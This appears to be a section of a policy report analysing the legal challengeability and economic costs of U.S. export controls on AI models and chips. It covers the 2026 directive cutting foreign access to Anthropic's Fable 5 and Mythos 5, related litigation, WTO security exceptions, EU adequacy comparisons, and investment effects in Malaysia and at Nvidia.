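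Changji Esquel had a respectable argument that the Secretary could not list anyone for human rights abuses. The Act tells the Secretary to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy under a stated policy, which covers weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure. Congress mentioned human rights only in a different paragraph.

The judges pointed to another clause, which lets the Secretary take any other action needed to carry out the Act unless a law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, and no law prohibited listing companies that violate them.

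The standard of review mattered more than this reading of the statute. To win an *ultra vires* claim, a plaintiff must show that Congress did not expressly bar review, that no other procedure is available, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in interpreting the law is not enough. The judges also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. They called the claim "a Hail Mary pass" (a desperate last attempt), a phrase the Supreme Court also used about *ultra vires* claims in a 2025 nuclear waste case.

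Changji Esquel also argued that the department had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before a listing. The D.C. Circuit doubted that it could hear such a claim and declined to examine the evidence. This would weaken a challenge to the November 2026 chip rule. The Secretary's duty to consult a colleague before adding a country comes from that rule, not from the Act, so a court might not intervene even if the Secretary skipped the consultation. A plaintiff would also struggle to make BIS prove that the risk of diversion in Brazil was unacceptable.

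Some limits on country lists are clear enough for a court to enforce. For example, taking India out of Computer Tier 3 would violate the specific command in section 1211. But only someone harmed by the change could sue, and exporters would welcome it.

In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025) warns in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that this exposes agencies such as BIS, which relies on broad terms like "national security" to justify its listings. But the decision does little to make such suits easier, because it changes the kind of review that § 4821 rules out. It leaves the remaining kind, *ultra vires* review, much as it was, and the D.C. Circuit had already held that this review is harder on challengers than Chevron was.

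### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The June directive depended on four claims about export law:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or the answers they give, are technology that export law covers.
2. Letting a foreigner use a hosted model exports that technology.
3. The Commerce Department can require a licence for this by private letter.
4. The requirement can cover every foreign national, not only people connected with hostile countries.

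The government never had to defend these claims before a judge. The arguments for and against them come mainly from the letter and from lawyers who analysed it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that model weights best fit the law's definition of covered technology. But the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, so requiring a licence for them would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees rather than ordinary users. Those employees included some of the researchers needed to fix the reported weakness.

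The model's answers might instead count as technology, which export rules define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could meet that definition. But, as Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He did not single out any category of answers or name a controlled item that they would help to build.

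For people inside the United States, using a model counts as an export under the regulations only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

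Comparisons with cloud computing and ordinary software support the users. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. If giving a foreigner a program's entire object code is not a release, it is hard to see why answering the foreigner's questions would be.

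The government would most likely reply that users could distill the model, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this danger, because it has repeatedly warned that Chinese labs extract its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review counters that distillation resembles reverse engineering from object code, which the rules don't restrict even though it is possible, if laborious.

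That answer is convincing on the text of the regulations but less so on policy. A distilled model has different weights but may have much of the original's ability, which is what the government cares about. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it would justify limits on suspiciously heavy use more easily than a ban on a Canadian lawyer's assistant. It is also unclear whether distillation prompted the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) says one report claimed officials worried that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, but that the report relied on a single source and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue.

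In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. But in 2022 Changji Esquel made the same kind of argument from a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the listing criteria, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it. The court reasoned that the bill would settle a disputed point and that an unenacted bill has no legal force.

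**Can a letter impose the requirement?** BIS had sent is-informed letters before, mostly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as a familiar tool but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

Lutnick relied partly on § 4817 of the Act, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The section allows interim controls, including by informing a company directly, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

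This may be the best *ultra vires* argument against the directive, because Congress wrote the procedure into the statute. The government could answer that it had another source of authority that did not require the procedure.

**Can § 744.22 cover every foreigner?** The other authority was § 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country, using a definition that excludes only U.S. citizens and lawful residents. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

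There is some basis for applying § 744.22 to allied countries. The regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, and an intelligence officer could use an account in an allied country. But by that reasoning BIS could restrict any product to any country, since any customer might be a front. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated 18 June, raised the question of what this new use of the powers means for other American developers. Even if a court agreed that BIS's reasoning is too broad, it might not intervene, because § 744.22 is a regulation and the D.C. Circuit doubts that violating a regulation can make an action *ultra vires*.

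Under ordinary review, the government would probably have lost on whether use counts as a release. Under the *Changji Esquel* standard, it would have had to show only that its reading did not obviously violate the Act, and it might well have done so.

### The free-speech argument

A model's answers are text, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than most goods. Section 4821 cannot remove that protection, so a challenger can bring a free speech claim without meeting the narrow *ultra vires* test.

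The best statutory support for a challenge comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), on which most American sanctions rest. The act bars the president from using it to block the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the directive, argued that this protected Fable 5 and its answers. But the limit applies only to IEEPA, and Lutnick's known authorities came from export law.

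Export regulations have a similar exception for software that its owner has made widely available. Harvard Law Review describes it as a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence is hard to combine with the claim that users never receive the technology, since a company has trouble arguing that it has published technology it never released. A lawyer could plead the two arguments as alternatives.

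People abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, so the plaintiff in a constitutional challenge would have to be an American user who wants to receive a model's answers or an American company that wants to provide them. The government would argue that it was restricting a tool's dangerous abilities, not anyone's ideas.

The nearest precedent is a case about encryption. In 1995 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed a licence to publish encryption code. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding it.

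### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Its contract gave it access to Fable 5, but some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that these developers could not do their jobs when access ended.

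Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot recover time lost while AI advances so quickly. It claimed that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim. Legion also objected that BIS had given Anthropic only about 90 minutes to comply, and that no export classification covered models hosted in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

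Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the Commerce Department at the time, and its public comment thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company has good reason not to sue an agency that can restore its product with one letter. Anthropic's customers have less to lose by suing, but they know less about the order. Legion was also challenging a letter addressed to someone else.

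The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Legion then dropped the case before any judge had decided the question it raised. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the question was whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

### Why a short control can escape judgment

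Federal courts decide only live disputes. Once the government lifts an order, a suit to overturn it is usually moot, meaning that a judgment would change nothing for the parties.

Even a fast court would have struggled to rule before the department restored access. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in California over a different measure, it got a preliminary injunction after 17 days, which is very quick given that the government normally has 60 days just to answer a complaint. Legion filed 11 days after the directive. At that speed, it would have had a ruling on 10 July, ten days after access was restored.

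The law has two exceptions for such cases. A defendant that voluntarily stops its conduct must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. Courts can also hear a dispute that ends too quickly to be litigated if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. Legion had grounds to invoke both. When Lutnick exempted approved organisations on 26 June, he wrote that a licence would "no longer be required" to export the model to them (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He dropped the requirement for those organisations but did not abandon the view that using the model is an export.

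Legion had little reason to continue, though. It had its model back, and a suit to set aside an order does not bring compensation for lost business. The government avoided a ruling that might have limited its power. Hoefer warns that separate enforcement actions can add up to something like a rule before anyone has written one. The government can also easily send similar letters when no court has reviewed the first.

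### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A court can reject a poorly documented security measure when the law lets it look at the documents. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

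On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. An official completed the assessment one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation.

The government's behaviour also did not fit the threat it alleged. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also claimed that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but later stopped relying on that claim.

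The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The judge also found that the designation was arbitrary and did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might commit sabotage.

A court could not have made most of these findings in a suit over the June directive. The Pentagon's decision was subject to the APA, so the government had to produce its file and the judge could compare its reasons with its evidence. The Export Control Reform Act imposes no such duty on the Commerce Department. The judge also had unusually direct evidence of a motive, including Hegseth's public complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", whereas Lutnick wrote nothing comparable in June.

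Anthropic lost only one major claim, its *ultra vires* argument that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The judge found that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

A second case on the same facts had the opposite outcome. The Pentagon had also used another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court upheld the exclusion and found no breach of the Act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

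The two statutes define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the statute before it required no hostile motive, so a company could be a risk because of "*what*" it does, "not *why*" it does it. The majority also called for more deference on questions of national security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute to target deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could make ordinary contract terms a ground for exclusion.

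Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. The D.C. Circuit's view matters most for export controls, because plaintiffs usually sue the Commerce Department in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote both the majority opinion and the *Changji Esquel* ruling. A company such as Legion could have sued in California, where it is based and where *Changji Esquel* is not binding, but judges there would still have had to apply § 4821.

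Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, won a modest victory in court after the Pentagon added it to the list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit held in 2026 that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply, but left the designation in place while officials corrected the procedure.

### What the tariff ruling changes

The Supreme Court has struck down one country-tiered regime, though it covered tariffs, not technology. In April 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from dozens of countries, at rates that varied by country. Small importers sued that month. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

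The ruling helps challengers generally, because the Court read the statute closely despite the president's declaration of an emergency, but it has little direct effect on access to models or chips. The majority held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. IEEPA expressly allows the president to block or prohibit transactions, and a ban on foreign access is a prohibition. Importers could also take an ordinary legal question to the specialist trade court, whereas exporters face § 4821.

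The government could reissue the June directive under IEEPA instead of the statute it now rests on. That would solve the problem of "release", since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but IEEPA's protection for informational materials would then apply. The Harvard Law Review concludes that neither statute clearly supports a ban on using a model.

### Trade law

Governments, unlike companies, can challenge an access tier at the WTO. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods, a member that gives an advantage to products destined for one country must give it to like products destined for every other member. This is the most-favoured-nation duty. The treaty also generally forbids members to restrict exports through licences. A tiered chip rule appears to break both obligations, since suppliers need a licence to export to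 Malaysia but not to Germany. The WTO's treaty on services has a similar most-favoured-nation duty, which might apply to hosted models.

The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three circumstances: when the action concerns nuclear materials, when it concerns arms or goods that supply a military establishment, and during war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has held for decades that each country alone decides whether the exception applies.

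Since 2019, WTO panels have rejected the position that a government alone decides whether the national security exception applies. In a dispute over Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that a government may largely judge for itself what is necessary to protect its security, but that the panel decides whether one of the circumstances listed in the exception exists. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency in international relations, which is one of those circumstances.

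The United States lost on the same reading in December 2022. One set of panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Another panel ruled against a labelling rule from 2020, when Washington ended Hong Kong's separate status and required its goods to be labelled as coming from China. That panel found that relations had not deteriorated enough to count as an emergency.

If Malaysia complained about the November 2026 chip rule, it could argue that no emergency exists between it and the United States. Washington could point to its rivalry with China, or argue that diverted chips would indirectly supply the Chinese military. The second argument would be stronger because it does not depend on relations with Malaysia, but a panel would still have to decide whether it applies to commercial chips bound for a commercial data centre.

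Winning at the WTO would bring Malaysia little. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings this way.

China filed a WTO complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, two months after BIS introduced them. It could have asked for a panel after 60 days of talks, but the dispute was still at the consultation stage in 2025. A complaint allows China to state its position formally, but a panel might have tested China's own export restrictions by the same standard.

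### How the European route compares

The table compares these routes with the European one, in which Schrems took a complaint to a national regulator and then to the Court of Justice.

| | EU adequacy decision | US export control | WTO complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone whose data a company could send abroad | A person or company the control harms, usually without constitutional claims if it is abroad | Member governments only |
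| On what ground | The country's protection is not essentially equivalent | The control violates the Constitution or a clear statutory prohibition | The measure discriminates between members or restricts exports, and no exception applies |
| How long it takes | 27 months for Safe Harbor; seven years from Schrems's first complaint to the end of Privacy Shield | About a year to an appeal ruling in *Changji Esquel*; no ruling in Legion's case | 26 months to a panel report for Hong Kong |
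| What a win does | Ends the listing throughout the EU at once | Sets the control aside, but BIS can issue another on a better basis | Little, if the United States appeals |

European judges examine whether a foreign country deserves its place on the list. American judges look mainly at whether the agency did something the law forbids, so a challenger can't win just by showing that it had a poor reason for putting Malaysia in a lower tier or leaving Poland out of a higher one. Lawsuits are therefore a serious threat to a European listing but a minor one to an American restriction. An American decision to loosen controls is even harder to challenge, because someone who thinks China should not get H200 chips can rarely show a personal injury.

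EU law has also let a targeted country sue over an export restriction. In 2017 the EU banned sales to Venezuela of equipment that its government could use for repression or for monitoring communications. Venezuela challenged the ban in 2018, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a foreign state can bring such a case. The General Court then considered and dismissed Venezuela's arguments in September 2023, more than five years after Venezuela sued.

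## What does unstable access cost firms and countries?

Unstable access costs a firm most when it has already spent money on something it cannot use elsewhere. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 because it held chips made for China and suddenly needed a licence to sell them there. Losing a European data listing cost most companies much less because they could switch to contract clauses, though regulators later fined a few of them heavily. Uncertainty can also lead investors to postpone projects or never propose them, and those losses appear in no company's accounts. Even so, spending on AI chips and data centres has grown through every change in the rules.

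### What a place on the European list is worth

The best measurements come from the EU's adequacy list. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how digital trade changed after the Commission listed a country. The paper uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as trade agreements. The model compares each pair of countries with its own past. It also removes the effects of anything that changed all of a country's exports or imports in the same year, such as a recession, and any steady growth the pair already showed.

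Their data cover 1995 to 2020, and they count publishing and broadcasting, telecoms, IT services and electronic equipment as digital trade. They tested whether digital trade between two countries rose after a listing, and whether it rose faster than the same countries' other trade.

| Trade between | Rise in digital trade after a listing | Rise compared with other trade |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and the United States | 8% | 8%, on weaker evidence |
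| The EU and other listed countries | No clear effect | 9% |
| The United States and other listed countries | 8% | 9% |
| Two listed countries, neither of them the United States | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The gains between the United States and other listed countries arise because firms may pass Europeans' data from one listed country to another. If the United States lost its listing, trade that doesn't involve the EU could therefore fall.

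These figures depend on the method. When the researchers widened the definition of digital trade to include services such as finance, health and education, the second test no longer showed a clear gain for the EU's own trade. Their trade data also lacked Uruguay and the five smallest territories on the list, so the estimates for countries other than the United States are based on six listings. *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the journal Economica, gives a gain of 7–9% relative to non-digital trade. An early draft, *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), gave 6–14%.

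These estimates measure what countries gained by joining, and a country that leaves might not lose the same amount. The data end in 2020, the year Privacy Shield fell, so they leave out the three years that followed without an American listing. The researchers mention a drop in digital exports after Safe Harbor ended in 2015 and a recovery the next year, but only as a possible explanation for an odd result in one of their checks. At most, the estimates support a rough guess that a lasting loss of listing would reduce digital trade by several per cent.

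*International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a listing may take five years or more to develop fully. Argentina's exports of digitally deliverable services to other listed countries eventually rose by about 28%, and Uruguay's by 11%. The Court of Justice ended Privacy Shield after four years, so if American trade responds as slowly, companies lost that listing before they got its full benefit.

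### Contract clauses and fines

Trade did not collapse when the two American listings ended, because companies could still send data under standard contractual clauses. The 8% gain is measured against countries whose firms rely on these clauses, so it is roughly the gain from a listing beyond what the clauses provide.

The clauses cost money to use. A firm has to map its data flows, often with outside consultants, and redraft the clauses whenever it changes what it does with the data. Multinationals can instead adopt binding corporate rules for transfers within the group, but regulators must approve them first. Ferracane and colleagues point out that much of this expense is fixed, so it burdens small firms most.

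The clauses also left companies exposed to regulators. No American listing was in force between 16 July 2020 and 10 July 2023, and transfers in that period led to two of the largest fines in European privacy law.

Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion in May 2023, about 1% of its 2022 revenue, for transferring European users' data to the United States. Meta had switched to standard contractual clauses and added safeguards, but the regulator found that these did not make up for the defects in American surveillance law that the Court of Justice had identified. The regulator also gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers, which could have disrupted Facebook throughout Europe. The Data Privacy Framework gave Meta a new legal basis before that deadline but did not cancel the fine, which Meta said it would appeal.

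The Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million in August 2024 for sending European drivers' data to the United States. The data included location records, payment details and, for some drivers, criminal and medical information. Uber had dropped the contract clauses in August 2021 and joined the new framework only in November 2023. Uber called the decision flawed and said it had complied with the law during a period of great uncertainty.

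The same gap led to a ruling against the European Commission. In March 2022 Thomas Bindl, a German citizen, registered for an event through a Commission website and signed in with his Facebook account, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. The Commission had no contract clauses covering the transfer, and in January 2025 the General Court ordered it to pay him €400.

These cases are a small share of the companies affected. Ferracane and colleagues count more than 5,300 companies that had joined Privacy Shield, and nearly all of them faced only paperwork and a small chance of a very large fine. Fewer have joined its successor. Some companies may have decided that a listing likely to be invalidated is not worth a second round of compliance work, but the figures don't show why they stayed away.

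### Nvidia's chips for China

The largest losses that companies have reported came from chip controls. On 9 April 2025, Nvidia received a letter requiring a licence to export the H20, its weakened chip for China. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

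The $4.5 billion charge covered unsold stock and orders Nvidia had already placed with suppliers. Without it, Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. Nvidia could not simply sell the chips elsewhere, because customers there could buy better ones. The charge is a cost, while the missing sales are revenue that would have come with its own costs, so the two should not be added together.

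Nvidia recovered little of its H20 business after the government granted licences in August 2025. By the time it filed its annual report, it had earned only about $60 million from sales under them, about 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter before the ban. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases. The terms were also unclear. Nvidia's finance chief said the government expected 15% of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). The company warned investors that such a request could bring lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

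The H200 followed a similar course in 2026 on a smaller scale. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and orders in the first half of its financial year (Nvidia, 2026). The US government had licensed small shipments to named customers, but China restricted the sales, which made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Nvidia also could not pass any of the 25% US tariff on to customers.

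A restriction can do lasting damage even if the government that imposed it later reverses it, because the other side has time to respond. Nvidia's August 2026 forecast assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China (Nvidia, 2026).

### Products built on Fable 5

No company has published a figure for what it lost when Fable 5 went offline for 19 days in June 2026. The most specific claim, reported in Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, is Legion LegalTech's statement that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. No court tested that claim.

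Few customers can have built much on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order would have done far more damage a year after launch, because businesses would have tuned their products to the model and promised their customers quality that an older one might not reach.

The legal advice that followed shows where the costs would come from. Greenberg Traurig told companies to search for every tool that might call the model, including sales software and systems that automatically adopt the newest version, and to record when they cut off access. Before switching to another model, a company should check whether its contracts, data rules or industry regulations require a new review. For example, a bank that has validated one model for checking loan documents may have to repeat the validation for its substitute.

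### Data centres in Malaysia

Malaysia shows the cost of moving to a stricter tier, although the evidence is only weeks old. It approved RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of all its approved investment.

Teoh reported that bankers had halted about half of the financing deals for new data centres before the November 2026 chip rule, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said the problem was physical because a centre that cannot import chips has no computing to sell. He added that no lender would finance a company once the United States began investigating it.

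Share prices also fell. YTL Power, whose group runs data centres as a partner of Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week beginning 10 November. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) cites a report that MN Holdings fell as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, the day after BIS released its text.

The new tier does not account for all of this. YTL's fall came as investors were trying to determine how much of its business depended on Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, and the same scandal alarmed the lenders. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry was already facing questions about financing and returns. Approvals may also have slowed before the rule. Malaysia had approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment by the end of June, so if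 the two official totals count the same projects, it approved only about RM28 billion more in the next three months.

The projects most at risk are those that planned to serve Chinese companies. Industry insiders estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity now serves them. Mustaffa quoted a former project manager who thought that up to half of the future capacity that operators had signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. Some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and would owe a penalty if they didn't use it. A property consultant in Johor was less gloomy and said that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective".

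Most of the loss would come from cancelled plans. Malaysia's 117 approved projects could eventually draw about 23.5 gigawatts, many times what the country's data centres supply today, so investors can still cancel much of the spending. Investors who did so would keep their money, but Malaysia would lose the construction, tax revenue and computing capacity.

### Why uncertainty costs money when nothing changes

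A threat can reduce investment even if the government never carries it out. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), the economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão showed this for Chinese exports to the United States. Each year, Congress could withdraw the low tariff rates these exports received, which would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods to about 31%. The House of Representatives voted to do so three times in the 1990s, but China never lost the low rates.

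When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the annual threat of higher US tariffs ended, although the tariffs its exporters actually paid hardly changed. Exports then grew fastest in the industries that had faced the largest potential tariff increases. Handley and Limão concluded that removing the threat explained more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

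Their explanation is that exporting requires spending that a firm cannot recover, on things such as finding distributors and adapting products. A firm can avoid wasting that money by waiting, so it enters the market only if the expected profit covers both the cost and the value of waiting. Their earlier paper, *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (2015), found a similar effect in Portugal. Portuguese exporters had preferential access to European markets before the country joined the European Community in 1986, and membership made that access secure.

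Data centres should be more sensitive to unstable access than most exporters. A developer pays for the building and its power connection years before earning the money back, so even a small risk of losing access could matter.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and returns 28 a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, which treats 110 next year as worth 100 today, the returns are worth about 106 today, so the project's net value is about 6.

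Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the country moves to a stricter tier, and that a downgrade ends all later returns. The developer receives the first payment with a probability of 90%, the second with a probability of 81%, and so on:

28 × [0.9/1.1 + (0.9/1.1)² + … + (0.9/1.1)⁵] ≈ 80

The project now has a net value of about −20. To break even, the developer would have to earn about 35 a year instead of 28, which means finding customers willing to pay a quarter more. At the original price, the project breaks even only if the yearly risk is about 2.1% or less. That threshold lies between the 1.3% upper limit for European findings about most countries and the rough 9% rate for findings about the United States.

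The assumption that a downgrade ends all returns is too pessimistic, because chips already delivered stay in place and, under the November 2026 chip rule, a centre can keep serving most customers. The next table repeats the calculation with milder downgrades.

| Share of returns the centre keeps after a downgrade | Net value at a 10% yearly risk | Yearly risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
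| None | −20 | 2.1% |
| Half | −7 | 4.3% |
| Three-quarters | About 0 | 9.2% |

The case of keeping half might fit a Malaysian centre that loses its Chinese tenants and cannot replace them. Some owners could gain from a downgrade, because chips already in Johor can rent for more if new ones become hard to import while demand stays high.

The example also shows why investors wait. Suppose there is only a 2% chance of a downgrade that wipes out all returns, and the developer will learn within a year, before the first payment, whether the country keeps its tier. There is no risk after that. Building today has an expected value of about +4 (0.98 × 106 − 100), but waiting a year and building only if the country keeps its tier is worth about +5.5 (0.98 × 6.1 ÷ 1.1). So the developer waits, and in 98 cases out of 100 the country keeps its tier but gets its data centre a year late.

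The bankers in Kuala Lumpur did much the same when they held back loans until Washington clarified its plans. But if waiting would let a rival take the tenants or the electricity reservation lapse, the developer might lose more than the 1.5 gained by waiting and should build at once.

### How buyers hedge

Some companies keep contract clauses for data transfers as a fallback to a listing, and others keep the data in Europe. In February 2025, Microsoft finished a system that lets European business customers store and process most of their data in the region. This reduces transfers but costs more than using one global network.

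Customers of AI models can spread their risk by building products that work with several suppliers. This approach requires more testing, because the same instructions produce different results on different models. It protects customers less from a government's decision than from a single company's failure. In June 2026, a customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI could have faced limits on the newest models from both.

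Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, solve that problem more completely. No foreign government can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. But the company is limited to the quality of the open models, and it needs chips to run them. In the filing that reported the H200 charge, Nvidia told investors that such models were rapidly gaining popularity with developers worldwide, and warned that this could reduce demand for its products if developers ran them mainly on competitors' hardware.

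Governments hedge by building computing capacity at home. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. These would still depend on imported chips for the foreseeable future, but installed chips would keep running if the rules tightened. Buying Chinese chips would reduce dependence on the United States but carries a legal risk, because BIS issued guidance in May 2025 warning against using some of them anywhere in the world.

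Contracts can determine who bears a loss. A change-in-law clause may let a tenant leave, or let an operator raise its price or delay delivery, when new rules make the original terms impossible to meet. Such clauses matter most for long commitments. An operator bears the whole risk if it has a five-year electricity contract but its tenants can leave after a new export rule. After the Megaspeed revelations, one analyst who followed YTL asked whether its contracts were enforceable and whether other customers would replace the lost demand.

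Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, which gives it some protection against losses at partners that focus on China. A partner at the limit still has nearly half of its sales at risk.

### Why investment kept rising

Investment rose after each reversal, which suggests that unstable rules may be less costly than the example implies. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year that included the H20 charge, up 65%, and the charge was about 2% of revenue. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Between April and July 2026, it raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion.

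Malaysia's record looks similar. The country approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021, before the United States restricted chip sales to China, and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Approved investment grew while the United States tightened its controls in 2023 and later published and abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

This is good evidence that uncertainty did not stop the boom and that demand for computing mattered far more than the rules, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty cost little. Investment might have grown faster under stable rules, and nobody has published an estimate of the difference. Handley and Limão could measure the effect of a threat because some industries faced a larger threat than others. A similar study of data centres would have to compare countries with different risks of a downgrade, and the November 2026 chip rule may make such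 a comparison possible.

Worldwide totals also don't show where the money went. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI. Changes to the country tiers could not cut an American site off from American chips, so this kind of spending can rise while projects elsewhere stall.

In Malaysia, the controls also helped cause the growth, because developers built data centres to rent chips to Chinese companies that could not import them. These developers were betting that the gap between the two tiers would last. Earlier rule changes had brought them customers, but the November rule narrowed the gap, and they now stand to lose from it.

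Large firms can absorb such a loss more easily than small ones. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales and replaced them many times over with orders from elsewhere. A Malaysian-owned company with one site in Johor cannot do that, and its tenants can move to the American-owned centre nearby, which needs no licence for the same chips.

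## What would make an access tier last longer?

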